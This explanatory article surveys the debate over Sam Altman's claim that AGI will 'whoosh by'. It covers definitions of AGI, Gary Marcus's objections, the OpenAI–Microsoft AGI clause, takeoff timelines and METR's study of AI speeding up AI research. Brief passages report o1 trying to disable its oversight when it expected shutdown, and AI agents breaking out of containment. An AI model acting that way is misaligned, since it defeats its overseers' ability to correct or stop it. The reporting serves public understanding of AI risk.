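# Critics of Sam Altman's claim that AGI will "whoosh by" and matter less than expected

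## What Altman said about AGI, from 2023 to 2025

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI began in 2015 as a research nonprofit, and its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual tasks, benefits everyone. In 2023 Altman presented AGI as a momentous and risky event. From late 2024 he said instead that AGI would come early, that daily life would at first go on much as before, and that the larger changes and dangers would come later. In December 2025 he suggested that AGI had perhaps already gone "whooshing by". Critics have attacked this claim from more than one side, others have defended it, and much of the argument depends on exactly what Altman said.

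Four terms recur in the dispute. AGI has no agreed definition, but OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires ability but not use, so a system could meet it as soon as it was trained, before any firm had put it to work. Altman's claim relies on that gap between ability and use. Superintelligence is AI that clearly surpasses the best humans; The Washington Times (2025) describes it as theoretical systems far beyond human ability in every cognitive domain. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and is called fast or slow depending on how long it takes. AI News (2025) reported that Altman declared in June 2025 that takeoff had started. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and households, including the changes in working practice that it requires.

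### The starting point in 2023

Altman (2023) wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post OpenAI published on 24 February, that AI systems "generally smarter than humans" could "help us elevate humanity" through greater abundance, a much faster world economy and new scientific knowledge. He also wrote that AGI itself would bring "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption", a warning that Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence* later cited against him.

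Altman told the US Senate in May 2023, "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." He added that government intervention "will be critical to mitigate the risks" of increasingly powerful models, as quoted in Metacast's *Contact*, a podcast transcript. He was talking about AI in general, so the testimony is weaker evidence than the post of where he then thought the danger lay. Ahead of the 2024 elections, he told TIME that AGI would be "the most powerful technology humanity has yet invented", with "real downsides".

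Beebom calls the later position a "flip-flop", which is partly fair, but Altman already preferred a gradual transition to a sudden one in the 2023 post. He argued that it would give people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. This is the reasoning behind iterative deployment, OpenAI's policy of releasing systems step by step so that society can adjust and faults can be found in use. By late 2024 Altman was predicting the gradual transition that he had treated in 2023 as something to work for.

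### The claim, from November 2024 to December 2025

Altman made an early version of the claim in 20VC's *Sam Altman* (2024), a podcast interview with Harry Stebbings released on 4 November. He expected the next five years to bring "an unbelievably rapid rate of improvement in technology itself", with new discoveries in AI and the rest of science. People would remark that "the AGI moment came and went", he said, but society would change "surprisingly little". He compared this to the Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a human's. He said that five years earlier, people would have denied that computers were going to pass it.

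The phrase "whooshed by", later attached to Altman's claim, appears in quotation marks in the headline of Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AGI would have 'whooshed by'*, where it refers to AGI. In the body of the article, it appears in the reporter's own sentence about the Turing test. The headline also leaves out Altman's long-term view. According to Recall's *Sam Altman* (2024), a machine-made summary of the episode, he expected significant social change but thought its nature and timing were hard to predict.

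Altman made his best-known statement a month later, on 4 December 2024, when Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed him at the DealBook Summit, held at Jazz at Lincoln Center in New York. The New York Times published the recording as *Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society* (2024). Altman guessed that OpenAI would reach AGI "sooner than most people in the world think" and that "it will matter much less". Heath's report for The Verge, *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, and Beebom both give this wording. Windows Central's *The safety concerns expressed actually don't come at the AGI moment* mistakenly prints "it won't matter much less", which reverses the meaning and doesn't fit what Altman said next.

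Altman went on to say that "a lot of the safety concerns" that OpenAI and others had raised "actually don't come at the AGI moment". He said AGI could arrive and the world would go on in mostly the same way, with faster growth, followed by "a long continuation from what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence". Heath reports that Altman expected economic disruption to come somewhat later than most people suppose because of "inertia in society". In the first couple of years, Altman said, "maybe not that much changes". He added, "And then maybe a lot changes," which short versions of the claim tend to leave out. On the same occasion, he defended iterative deployment. McKay's *OpenAI's Altman* quotes him as saying, "We need to start while the stakes are lower."

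Two texts from the following weeks help clarify what Altman meant. In January 2025 he wrote on his blog, as TIME reported, that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI", adding "as we have traditionally understood it". By his own account, then, the AGI he thought was near was AGI in the traditional sense. He described the timing of its effects most clearly in his essay *Three Observations* (2025). "Life will go on mostly the same in the short run," he wrote, and people in 2025 would mostly spend their time as they had in 2024, but "the long-term changes to our society and economy will be huge".

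In October 2025 Altman repeated the argument in an interview with Ben Horowitz and Erik Torenberg of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), this time using the word "whooshing" himself. In a16z's transcript, *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, he says that the popular version of the Turing test "sort of went whooshing by" and that the world "freaked out" for a week or two and then carried on. He later says of AGI, "It'll go whooshing by", and predicts that the world will change less than people think.

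Altman's reason had changed by October, however. At DealBook, he had said the effects would come late because institutions move slowly. In October, he said that people and societies are "so much more adaptable than we think" and that the passage to AGI would be "more continuous than we thought". If people adapt that easily, change can happen on time and still feel ordinary, so a lack of shock would be a poor measure of how much had changed. Altman had made a related point about shifting standards on another occasion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI*, he said that "a lot of people" would have counted systems like GPT-4 as AGI ten years earlier, but now see a nice little chatbot.

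The Turing test is a weak guide to how much AGI will matter. A machine can pass it by holding a conversation, but AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it could do most of the work that people are paid for, so it would be odd if its arrival caused no more stir. Altman seems to have recognized the difference. In the October interview he said that his personal equivalent of the Turing test was AI doing science, which would be "a real change to the world", and that he expected models to make important discoveries within two years.

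Altman was less reassuring about safety in the October interview than at DealBook. According to a16z's transcript, he expected "some really strange or scary moments" and "some really bad stuff", as with earlier technologies, after which society would develop guardrails. Yet he thought most regulation had more downsides than benefits, and wanted careful safety testing only for models that were "extremely superhuman". That is a much higher threshold than in his Senate testimony, where he called for intervention over "increasingly powerful models".

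In the last of these statements, Altman came close to saying that AGI had already arrived. Kantrowitz (2025) interviewed him for *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math*, an episode of the Big Technology Podcast published on 18 December. Kantrowitz reminded Altman that he had described GPT-5, OpenAI's model of that summer, as smarter than people in almost every way, and asked whether that made it AGI. Altman replied that the models had great raw intelligence but could not notice that they had failed at a task, learn how to do it, and get it right the next day, as a toddler can. He thought almost everyone would agree that a model with that ability was very like AGI, and that many people would say the same of models without it. He called the term "very under-defined", a phrase that Hiner picked out in *Altman on OpenAI's IPO, jobs, AGI and GPT-6*.

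Altman suggested that people stop arguing over the word "AGI". "My proposal", he said, was to agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by". He said it had made little difference to the world so far but would in the long term, and he was ready to grant that "we built AGIs". Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* ends the sentence there and starts the next with "At some point", but the spoken words could just as naturally be read as "we built AGIs at some point", a vaguer concession. He described the present as a "fuzzy period" in which opinions differ on whether AGI exists, which stops short of announcing that OpenAI had built it.

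### Altman's test for superintelligence

After giving up on one definition, Altman suggested another for the next stage, superintelligence. A system would qualify when it could do a better job as President of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large scientific laboratory than any person could, "even with the assistance of AI". He drew the last condition from chess, where, after computers first beat the best humans, a human and a computer together played better than the computer alone for a time, until the human began to make the play worse.

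Three months earlier, in September 2025, he had used a different test. Fortune (2025) reported that he told the German newspaper Die Welt that AI making scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own" would start to feel like superintelligence, and that this would be plausible in another couple of years. The December test is harder to pass, since a system might make such discoveries in one field and still be bad at running anything. It is also harder to apply, because researchers can check a proof or repeat an experiment but can't run a country twice, once under a president and once under a machine, to compare the results.

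Altman's forecast also changed. In December 2025 he thought superintelligence by this standard was "a long way off". At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he repeated the part about chief executives, "certainly me" included, according to Angelo (2026). His new forecast appears in the headline of a MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East article, *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*. The change matters for Altman's DealBook claim that there would be a "long continuation" between AGI and superintelligence.

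### Four assertions

Critics often treat all this as a single claim. It contains four:

1. AGI arrives early.
2. Little changes in the first years after it arrives.
3. After that, a great deal may change.
4. The main safety concerns belong to a later stage, on the way to superintelligence.

A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. The claim that AGI will arrive early depends on what machines can do and how the term is defined, while the claim that little will change at first depends on how fast the technology spreads. Someone who doubts that AGI is near could therefore still agree that society would absorb it slowly. The claim about safety also assumes a slow takeoff. If superintelligence followed AGI within months, there would be hardly any time to prepare between the two, and the precautions would have to be in place before AGI arrived. Inertia can make an accounting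 department take years to reorganise, but it doesn't stop someone from misusing a powerful system in the meantime.

Altman also hedged more than his critics tend to report. He said "maybe" about both the quiet start and the upheaval after it, and he said only that "a lot of" the safety concerns would not come with AGI, so some still might. He did not claim in any of the four assertions that AI will prove unimportant.

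"It will matter much less" is thus a claim about timing as much as about size. Altman expected the arrival of AGI to be a smaller event than people imagined, but he did not lower his estimate of the total change to come. At DealBook he placed "a lot" of change after the first couple of years, in *Three Observations* he called the long-term changes "huge", and on the Big Technology Podcast he corrected himself in mid-sentence to say that AGI would change the world in the long term. He moved most of the expected effect, and most of the danger, from the moment of AGI to the years after it. A quiet year after a supposed AGI would therefore fit his prediction, but it would not show that the later upheaval is coming.

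The three main responses address different assertions. Critics who say Altman redefined AGI dispute that it will arrive early. They argue that AGI looks near, and its first effects look small, because the word now means something weaker. Some add that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave the company a financial reason to reach the milestone. Critics who say the claim hides the danger dispute that the safety concerns come later, and that takeoff will be slow, which the first assertion depends on. Defenders who point to the slow diffusion of technology support the quiet start, and most also support the larger change afterwards. They say much less about when AGI will arrive or when it will become dangerous.

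## The charge that AGI was redefined

On the day Altman made his DealBook remark, Heath accused him in The Verge of redefining AGI. Heath compared the remark with OpenAI's promise, nearly two years earlier, that AGI would "elevate humanity", and wrote that Altman had made the company's definition sound "less grand than it used to be". Heath argued that OpenAI's leaders now seemed to use "superintelligence" for what they had once called AGI. Altman had said superintelligence could arrive "in a few thousand days". Heath had also heard that OpenAI intended to combine its language models and declare the result to be AGI.

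Most of this evidence concerns the effects of AGI, and a company can change its forecast of those effects without changing its definition. Altman gave society's inertia as a reason for changing the forecast. To show that the definition changed, a critic has to compare what a system must be able to do to count as AGI before and after the alleged change. Heath gives one older standard, "automate the great majority of intellectual labor", and attributes the phrase to OpenAI's charter. The charter's actual wording is outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", but both standards are demanding.

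### Marcus's definition and tests

Gary Marcus makes a fuller version of the charge in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, an essay from around the start of 2025. Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University who has criticized large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, for years. His essay doesn't mention the DealBook remark and criticizes a habit he sees across the industry.

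Marcus holds that AGI has long had a reasonably clear meaning. His definition, from May 2023, is intelligence that is flexible and general, and at least as resourceful and reliable as a human's. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, two of the people who coined the term, approved the definition. Around the same time, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis drew up concrete tests for a bet that Marcus offered Elon Musk. An AI should be able to watch a film or read a novel and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' motives and the plot twists. It should be able to work as a competent cook in any kitchen. A more demanding test is to convert any proof from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form a computer can verify.

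Against this standard Marcus describes four ways of weakening the term:

- People define AGI by the share of paid work that it can do, as OpenAI's charter does. Marcus objects that separate, specialized systems could replace every job one at a time without any of them being general.
- OpenAI and Microsoft define it by profit, a standard by which, Marcus writes, iPhones "achieved AGI long ago".
- Enthusiasts fit the definition to whatever current systems do, as he says Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig did in October 2023.
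- Writers discuss the consequences of AGI without defining it at all. Marcus's example is a blog post by Altman.

The chronology of the first item is wrong. Marcus treats OpenAI's phrase of February 2023, "generally smarter than humans", as the earlier and better standard, and says that "mission creep" followed. But The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* quoted the charter's economic definition on 10 April 2018, nearly five years earlier. *The OpenAI Mission*, by Brockman and Sutskever, repeated it almost word for word when OpenAI set up a new legal structure to raise capital. OpenAI therefore began with the economic definition and later used a looser, more cognitive phrase alongside it. Marcus can still fault OpenAI for choosing a definition in 2018 that left out generality, and the point about replacing jobs one by one is good, but the charter does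 not show that OpenAI retreated after 2023.

Marcus replied more directly to Altman in January 2025, after Altman wrote in his blog post *Reflections* that he was confident about building AGI in the traditional sense. Altman also wrote that OpenAI was turning to superintelligence "in the true sense of the word", according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI can confidently build AGI*. In *Sam Altman thinks that AGI is basically a solved problem*, Marcus took the traditional meaning for granted and disputed Altman's confidence. He argued that language models handle familiar problems well but falter on unfamiliar ones, citing a 30 percent drop in the score of OpenAI's o1 model when researchers made small changes, such as new variable names, to competition mathematics problems. He also said that models still lacked reliable common sense and made things up. He added that he was not completely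 certain AGI was out of sight and would look at new evidence.

Two weeks later, Altman tried to calm rumors that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*). Marcus said Altman was walking back the claim. That goes too far, since a company can know how to build something it hasn't yet built. In August 2025, after the release of GPT-5, Marcus accused Altman in *Things are so desperate at OpenAI* of "retrenching like mad" because nobody believed AGI was imminent anymore. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* extended the accusation to the whole industry, saying it was dropping the term "AGI" because language models could not reach that goal. About eight months later, however, OpenAI was using the term more boldly than ever.

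### The contract with Microsoft

Heath also suggested that OpenAI had a motive to lower the bar for AGI, since doing so could be worth a great deal of money. Its deal with Microsoft had "what amounts to an escape hatch", which would open when OpenAI declared AGI, even if it had not reached superintelligence.

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces this clause from Microsoft's 2019 investment, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to raise money. Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI alone could decide when it had done so, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

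In December 2024 The Information reported a much more exact condition, which Willison quotes. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The AI Now Institute calls the logic "straightforwardly commercial". The condition protected investors, who would keep their rights until OpenAI had technology that could generate their full return. Marcus's joke about iPhones is fair if the figure is meant as a definition of intelligence, but as a contract term it made a premature declaration harder, because OpenAI could not meet it by relabeling a modest chatbot. The condition is also hard to reconcile with Fortune's account, unless OpenAI's power was to decide whether its systems had met the threshold.

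The two companies then dismantled the clause in stages. In the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and cover systems built after AGI. Three things still depended on the panel:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the exclusive sale of access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, would last until AGI.
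- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement, quoted by Willison, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging it had not changed. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement, under which Microsoft's license still ran through 2032 but was no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. The payment rate stayed at 20 percent, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI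 Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported in late July that the companies had revised the deal "again", but the main change in that report, the end of exclusivity, was already in the April terms. In September Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger.

This history makes the clause a weaker explanation for what OpenAI says about AGI. When Altman spoke at DealBook in December 2024, the clause was in full force. A year later, when he proposed agreeing that AGI had gone "whooshing by", OpenAI would have needed the panel's approval to gain anything from that claim. Brockman made the company's boldest statement about AGI more than four months after the clause ended. OpenAI had other reasons to make such a statement. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, thinks Brockman was simply using a marketing term to his advantage. Although the clause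 gave OpenAI a reason to say that AGI was near, it gave the company none to say that AGI would matter little.

Microsoft had the opposite interest while the clause lasted. According to Gizmodo, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AGI as the contract defined it would not come soon, and dismissed any self-declared achievement of AGI as "benchmark hacking". A financial interest doesn't prove either Altman or Nadella wrong, but it is a good reason to judge both men's claims by independent evidence of what the systems can do.

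### Four standards applied to the systems of late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Siegler. When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

The standards in the dispute give different results for Astra and similar systems:

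| Standard | What a system must do | Verdict for late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Outperform humans, with great autonomy, at most economically valuable work | Not shown |
| Marcus's definition (2023) | Match human flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability | Not met, mainly on reliability |
| Marcus and Davis's proof test | Turn arbitrary written proofs into checkable form | Close |
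| Marcus and Davis's kitchen test | Cook competently in any kitchen | Not met by software alone |
| Reported profit threshold | Be able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Not shown |
| Altman's superintelligence test (December 2025) | Run a country, a large company or a laboratory better than any person using AI | Not met |

The charter's standard depends on what counts as work. If it includes nursing, building and cooking, a system that exists only as software does not meet it. If only desk work counts, the answer depends on reliability. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology and business site, says that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours on tasks that it completes half the time, but only about 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80 percent of the time. Few employers would accept a worker who failed at half of the long assignments. Bauschard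 (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, calls Astra "proto-AGI", arguing that the public evidence does not show superiority at most economically valuable work.

Astra also falls short of Marcus's definition on reliability. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) quotes figures showing that Astra scored 63 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, and 99 percent when connected through different software. A score that depends so much on the setup is hard to interpret as a measure of general ability. Huxiu adds that Astra invents useful notation for a new problem more efficiently than the median person, but discards it afterwards and so can't build on it in the next task.

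AI has come closest to passing the proof test, even though Marcus and Davis placed it at the upper end. Models now write mathematical proofs in a form that software can check. The kitchen test, which almost any adult could pass, still requires a capable robot. The tests about films and novels are harder to score, because Marcus and Davis did not say how many mistakes a system may make about a character's motives.

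The profit threshold required OpenAI only to have systems able to earn the money, not to have earned it already. A sufficiently optimistic forecast might have satisfied it, but under the April contract nobody has to decide whether it has been met. Altman's test for superintelligence, which is to run a country, is the furthest from being met. Huxiu describes an AI that ran a San Francisco shop by itself, fell behind on the rent, approved leave without checking, and lost $62,000 in the first four months. One shop is thin evidence about what the best models could manage, but running a country is much harder than running a shop.

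Nobody has shown that AGI has arrived as OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it. Altman's willingness in December 2025 to grant that "we built AGIs" and Brockman's welcome to the AGI era both rely on a weaker standard. The charge of redefinition is stronger against these later statements than against the DealBook remark, which was a forecast.

### Whether AGI ever had one meaning

Altman's defenders can reply that AGI never had a fixed definition for anyone to weaken. Huxiu's history of the term supports them. Mark Gubrud, a physicist, used the phrase in 1997 in a paper on military technology that hardly anyone noticed. A few years later, Legg suggested it independently to researchers who needed a book title, because "artificial intelligence" had come to cover everything from chess programs to spam filters. Huxiu finds four incompatible definitions in use now. OpenAI defines AGI by economic value,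 the researcher François Chollet by efficient learning, Google DeepMind by a profile of cognitive abilities, and Anthropic by how much AI speeds up research. The article concludes that AGI can't have arrived because the argument would have stopped if it had, but people can keep arguing about a vague word whatever machines can do.

Altman has repeatedly conceded that the term AGI is vague. In January 2025 he called it "a very sloppy term" and said that some people would apply it to each of OpenAI's five levels of progress (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman: OpenAI's New Model Passes AGI Threshold*, 2025). In August he said it was "not a super useful term". According to *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), a post on an apparently automated blog, he called it "an irrelevant marketing term" days before Brockman's briefing.

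Altman said of AGI on the Big Technology Podcast that "we never defined that", as quoted by Windows Central, but OpenAI had defined it in its charter and, reportedly, in a contract. If AGI has no settled meaning, neither does the promise in *Reflections* to build it "as we have traditionally understood it". The vagueness excuses Altman from the charge of breaking a clear definition, but it also leaves little content in the claim that AGI will come soon.

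In *Nature* in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues argued that AI already has human-level intelligence, partly because models pass the Turing test. Marcus, Quattrociocchi and Capraro wrote a reply, a longer version of which appeared as *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that benchmarks measure narrow skills under controlled conditions, that developers train models to do well on them, and that giving the same answers as people does not show that a model judges as people do. In one experiment they cite, people and language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people became less confident and the models mostly did not.

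That experiment is good evidence of a weakness that matters in practice. The rest of the reply is weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discount AI's mathematical results as solutions to isolated and sometimes obscure problems, but the results of autumn 2026 no longer fit that description. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. A small economic effect would be consistent with both their view and Altman's, since he expects AGI to have little effect at first. Their argument that behavior is insufficient evidence of intelligence would also count against Marcus's tests, since watching a film and explaining the plot is behavior too.

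Marcus has become more cautious about the newest systems. In December 2025 he told Axios that language models were plainly not AGI (*Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). He called Astra "pretty impressive" and took some credit for it because it builds symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he had advocated for years. When OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus said in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that the model behind them could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or could have no generality at all. Outsiders couldn't tell which, because OpenAI had not disclosed its method or failure rate.

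### The charge in reverse

Other writers accuse the doubters of moving the goalposts. Casey Newton, a technology journalist, argued this in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published within days of the DealBook interview. He noted that GPT-4 correctly answered the prompts that Marcus had used to embarrass GPT-2 and GPT-3. Critics kept "staring at the floor" of what AI could do, he wrote, while its developers raised the ceiling. He argued that this gave false comfort to people who expected the industry to collapse, because the systems were already useful and already showing worrying behavior. He cited OpenAI's published finding that o1 tried to disable its oversight in 5 percent of test cases where it was given reason to expect that it would be shut down for pursuing its goal.

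The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the accusation more sharply in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). He recalls that twenty years ago, skeptical colleagues would have agreed to panic once AI agents broke out of containment or solved one of mathematics' Millennium Problems. He writes that both have now happened and that the doubters respond by naming something AI hasn't done yet.

The accusation fits Marcus only partly. He published his definition in 2023 and has kept to it. But he never said how reliable a system must be to count as comparable to a human, so he can keep saying that a system isn't AGI as long as it makes mistakes that people don't. He replied to Newton that new models learn the published examples and still fail on slight variations.

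Marcus also denied that he was offering anyone comfort. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he wrote that AGI will come, "just not soon", and that a system can be both stupid and dangerous, for instance when someone uses it to produce propaganda or choose military targets. He argued that even a 5 percent chance that he was wrong about the pace of progress was reason enough to start preparing immediately. His position on regulation is therefore close to that of the critics who worry most about safety, but many of them disagree with him about timing. They accept Altman's view that AGI is near, and fear it for that reason.

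## The objection that the claim hides the danger

The critics in this group agree with Altman that AGI is near, but they object that his claim makes a dangerous transition sound safe by encouraging people to expect little at first and worry later. Their most detailed reply is to an essay that Altman published six months after his DealBook remark. An earlier criticism came from Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence. When he left in May 2024, before Altman had made either statement, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Leike was criticizing the company's priorities, not its forecasts, but his complaint bears on Altman's claim because a long interval before superintelligence helps only if companies use it to prepare.

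### Mowshowitz's reply to "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, a 10 June post on his blog, that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology advances too fast for people to follow or predict. Altman wrote that the world was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He thought AI would probably produce new insights in 2026 and robots might do real-world tasks in 2027. AI tools were already helping researchers build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". In the full version, each generation of AI would build a more capable successor. Yet he expected living through these changes to feel "impressive but manageable", and said people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes.

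Toward the end of the essay, Altman discussed the dangers and proposed two steps. The first was to solve the alignment problem, which he described as guaranteeing that AI systems act toward what people collectively want over the long term. The second was to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) overlooks this passage when it sums up the essay as saying that AI is "all upside". But the essay is more reassuring than the DealBook remark. At DealBook Altman said many of the safety concerns would arise after AGI, on the way to superintelligence, and in the essay he expected that period to be gentle too.

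The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for publishing his views and then attacked them passage by passage. He argued that "actually building" superintelligence makes the world look strange, while being close to building it doesn't. He called the present the calm before the storm, or simply "how exponentials work". The logic is sound, and Altman can hardly dispute it, since he also expected a quiet period before larger changes. However, Mowshowitz attributed the quiet mostly to people not knowing what existing systems could do, which helps Altman's defenders.

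Altman also wrote that people can adapt "to almost anything". Mowshowitz replied that people can't adapt to things that kill them, or compete with something sufficiently more capable than they are. Workers found new jobs after the industrial revolution because there was still much that machines couldn't do. If AI does the new jobs better too, that precedent no longer applies. Mowshowitz's example is chess, where human help improved the computer's play only for a time. Altman used the same example six months later in his test for superintelligence. The argument depends on AI surpassing people at nearly everything, including physical work, but Altman assumes much the same in his essay when he predicts superintelligence and robots that build other robots.

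Four months before Altman's "whooshing" interview, Mowshowitz wrote that the singularity would "give a whoosh as it flies by", like the deadlines in Douglas Adams's joke, and that people would then find their services "no longer required". He meant that superintelligence would leave people behind, whereas Altman meant that they would hardly notice AGI.

Mowshowitz objected that "solve the alignment problem" names a goal but gives no method. He also saw a conflict between Altman's two steps. If every system acts toward what humanity collectively wants, users can't have the wide freedom that Altman promised them, and somebody has to decide what humanity wants. Altman left such questions to a public conversation that he said should start soon, but he offered no answers. Altman's essay was too short to contain a technical plan, and Mowshowitz granted that this was not its purpose. A commenter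 on Mowshowitz's post made the fairer complaint that the essay never suggests alignment might be hard.

The last objection concerned the essay's tone. Altman closed with the wish "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence." Mowshowitz found it hard not to read this, and much of the essay, to mean "so don't regulate me", which is an inference about Altman's motive. Altman did ask society to set "broad bounds" on how people use AI, though he named no law or agency that might set them.

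### The gap between AGI and superintelligence

Moving the danger from AGI to superintelligence is reassuring only if people have enough time between the two to prepare. Preparing means finding ways to control very capable systems, and passing laws and training inspectors to make companies use those methods. This can be slow; the European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force. The following timelines use invented dates and assume that preparation takes four years.

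| Illustration | Long gap | Short gap |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | 2027 | 2027 |
| Superintelligence arrives | 2035 | 2028 |
| Time between them | 8 years | 1 year |
| Latest year to start preparing | 2031 | 2024 |

With the long gap between AGI and superintelligence, people could wait until four years after AGI to start preparing and still be ready. With the short gap, they would have had to start three years before AGI, and learning that the danger comes with superintelligence would give them only one more year to prepare.

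Altman's forecast makes the problem harder. If AGI goes "whooshing by" and people agree only afterward that it has arrived, they can't use its arrival as the signal to start preparing.

Recursive self-improvement could shorten the gap. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the classic argument, made by the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. Good reasoned that a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity must also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

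A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose getting from AGI to superintelligence would take eight years of research at the old pace. If AI doubles the pace once, the work takes four years. If the pace then doubles again each year, researchers do two years' worth of work in the first year and four in the second, and finish the remaining two years' worth in three months. The gap falls from eight years to two and a quarter. But the calculation ignores bottlenecks. Experiments need computing power, and companies can't build chip factories or power plants as fast as AI can produce ideas.

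Altman accepted the main point of this objection in 2023. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that AGI able to speed up its own progress could bring major changes "surprisingly quickly", and that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The most detailed public evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The team examined computing power, staffing, employee surveys, and performance data for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Faster growth in computing power did not explain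 the change, and the team tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the researchers analyze the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Tasks with clear answers may also be a poor guide to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the study and was about to sell shares to the public, which gave the company a reason to welcome a finding of rapid progress.

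Even if the central estimate is right, doubling the pace would only halve the gap, not cut it from years to weeks. The larger worry is that the pace may keep rising, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that a trend over about a year of benchmark scores will continue into research that no system has yet done alone. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is skeptical that such a takeoff will happen at all.

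METR judged the immediate danger to be milder. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But the reviewers thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

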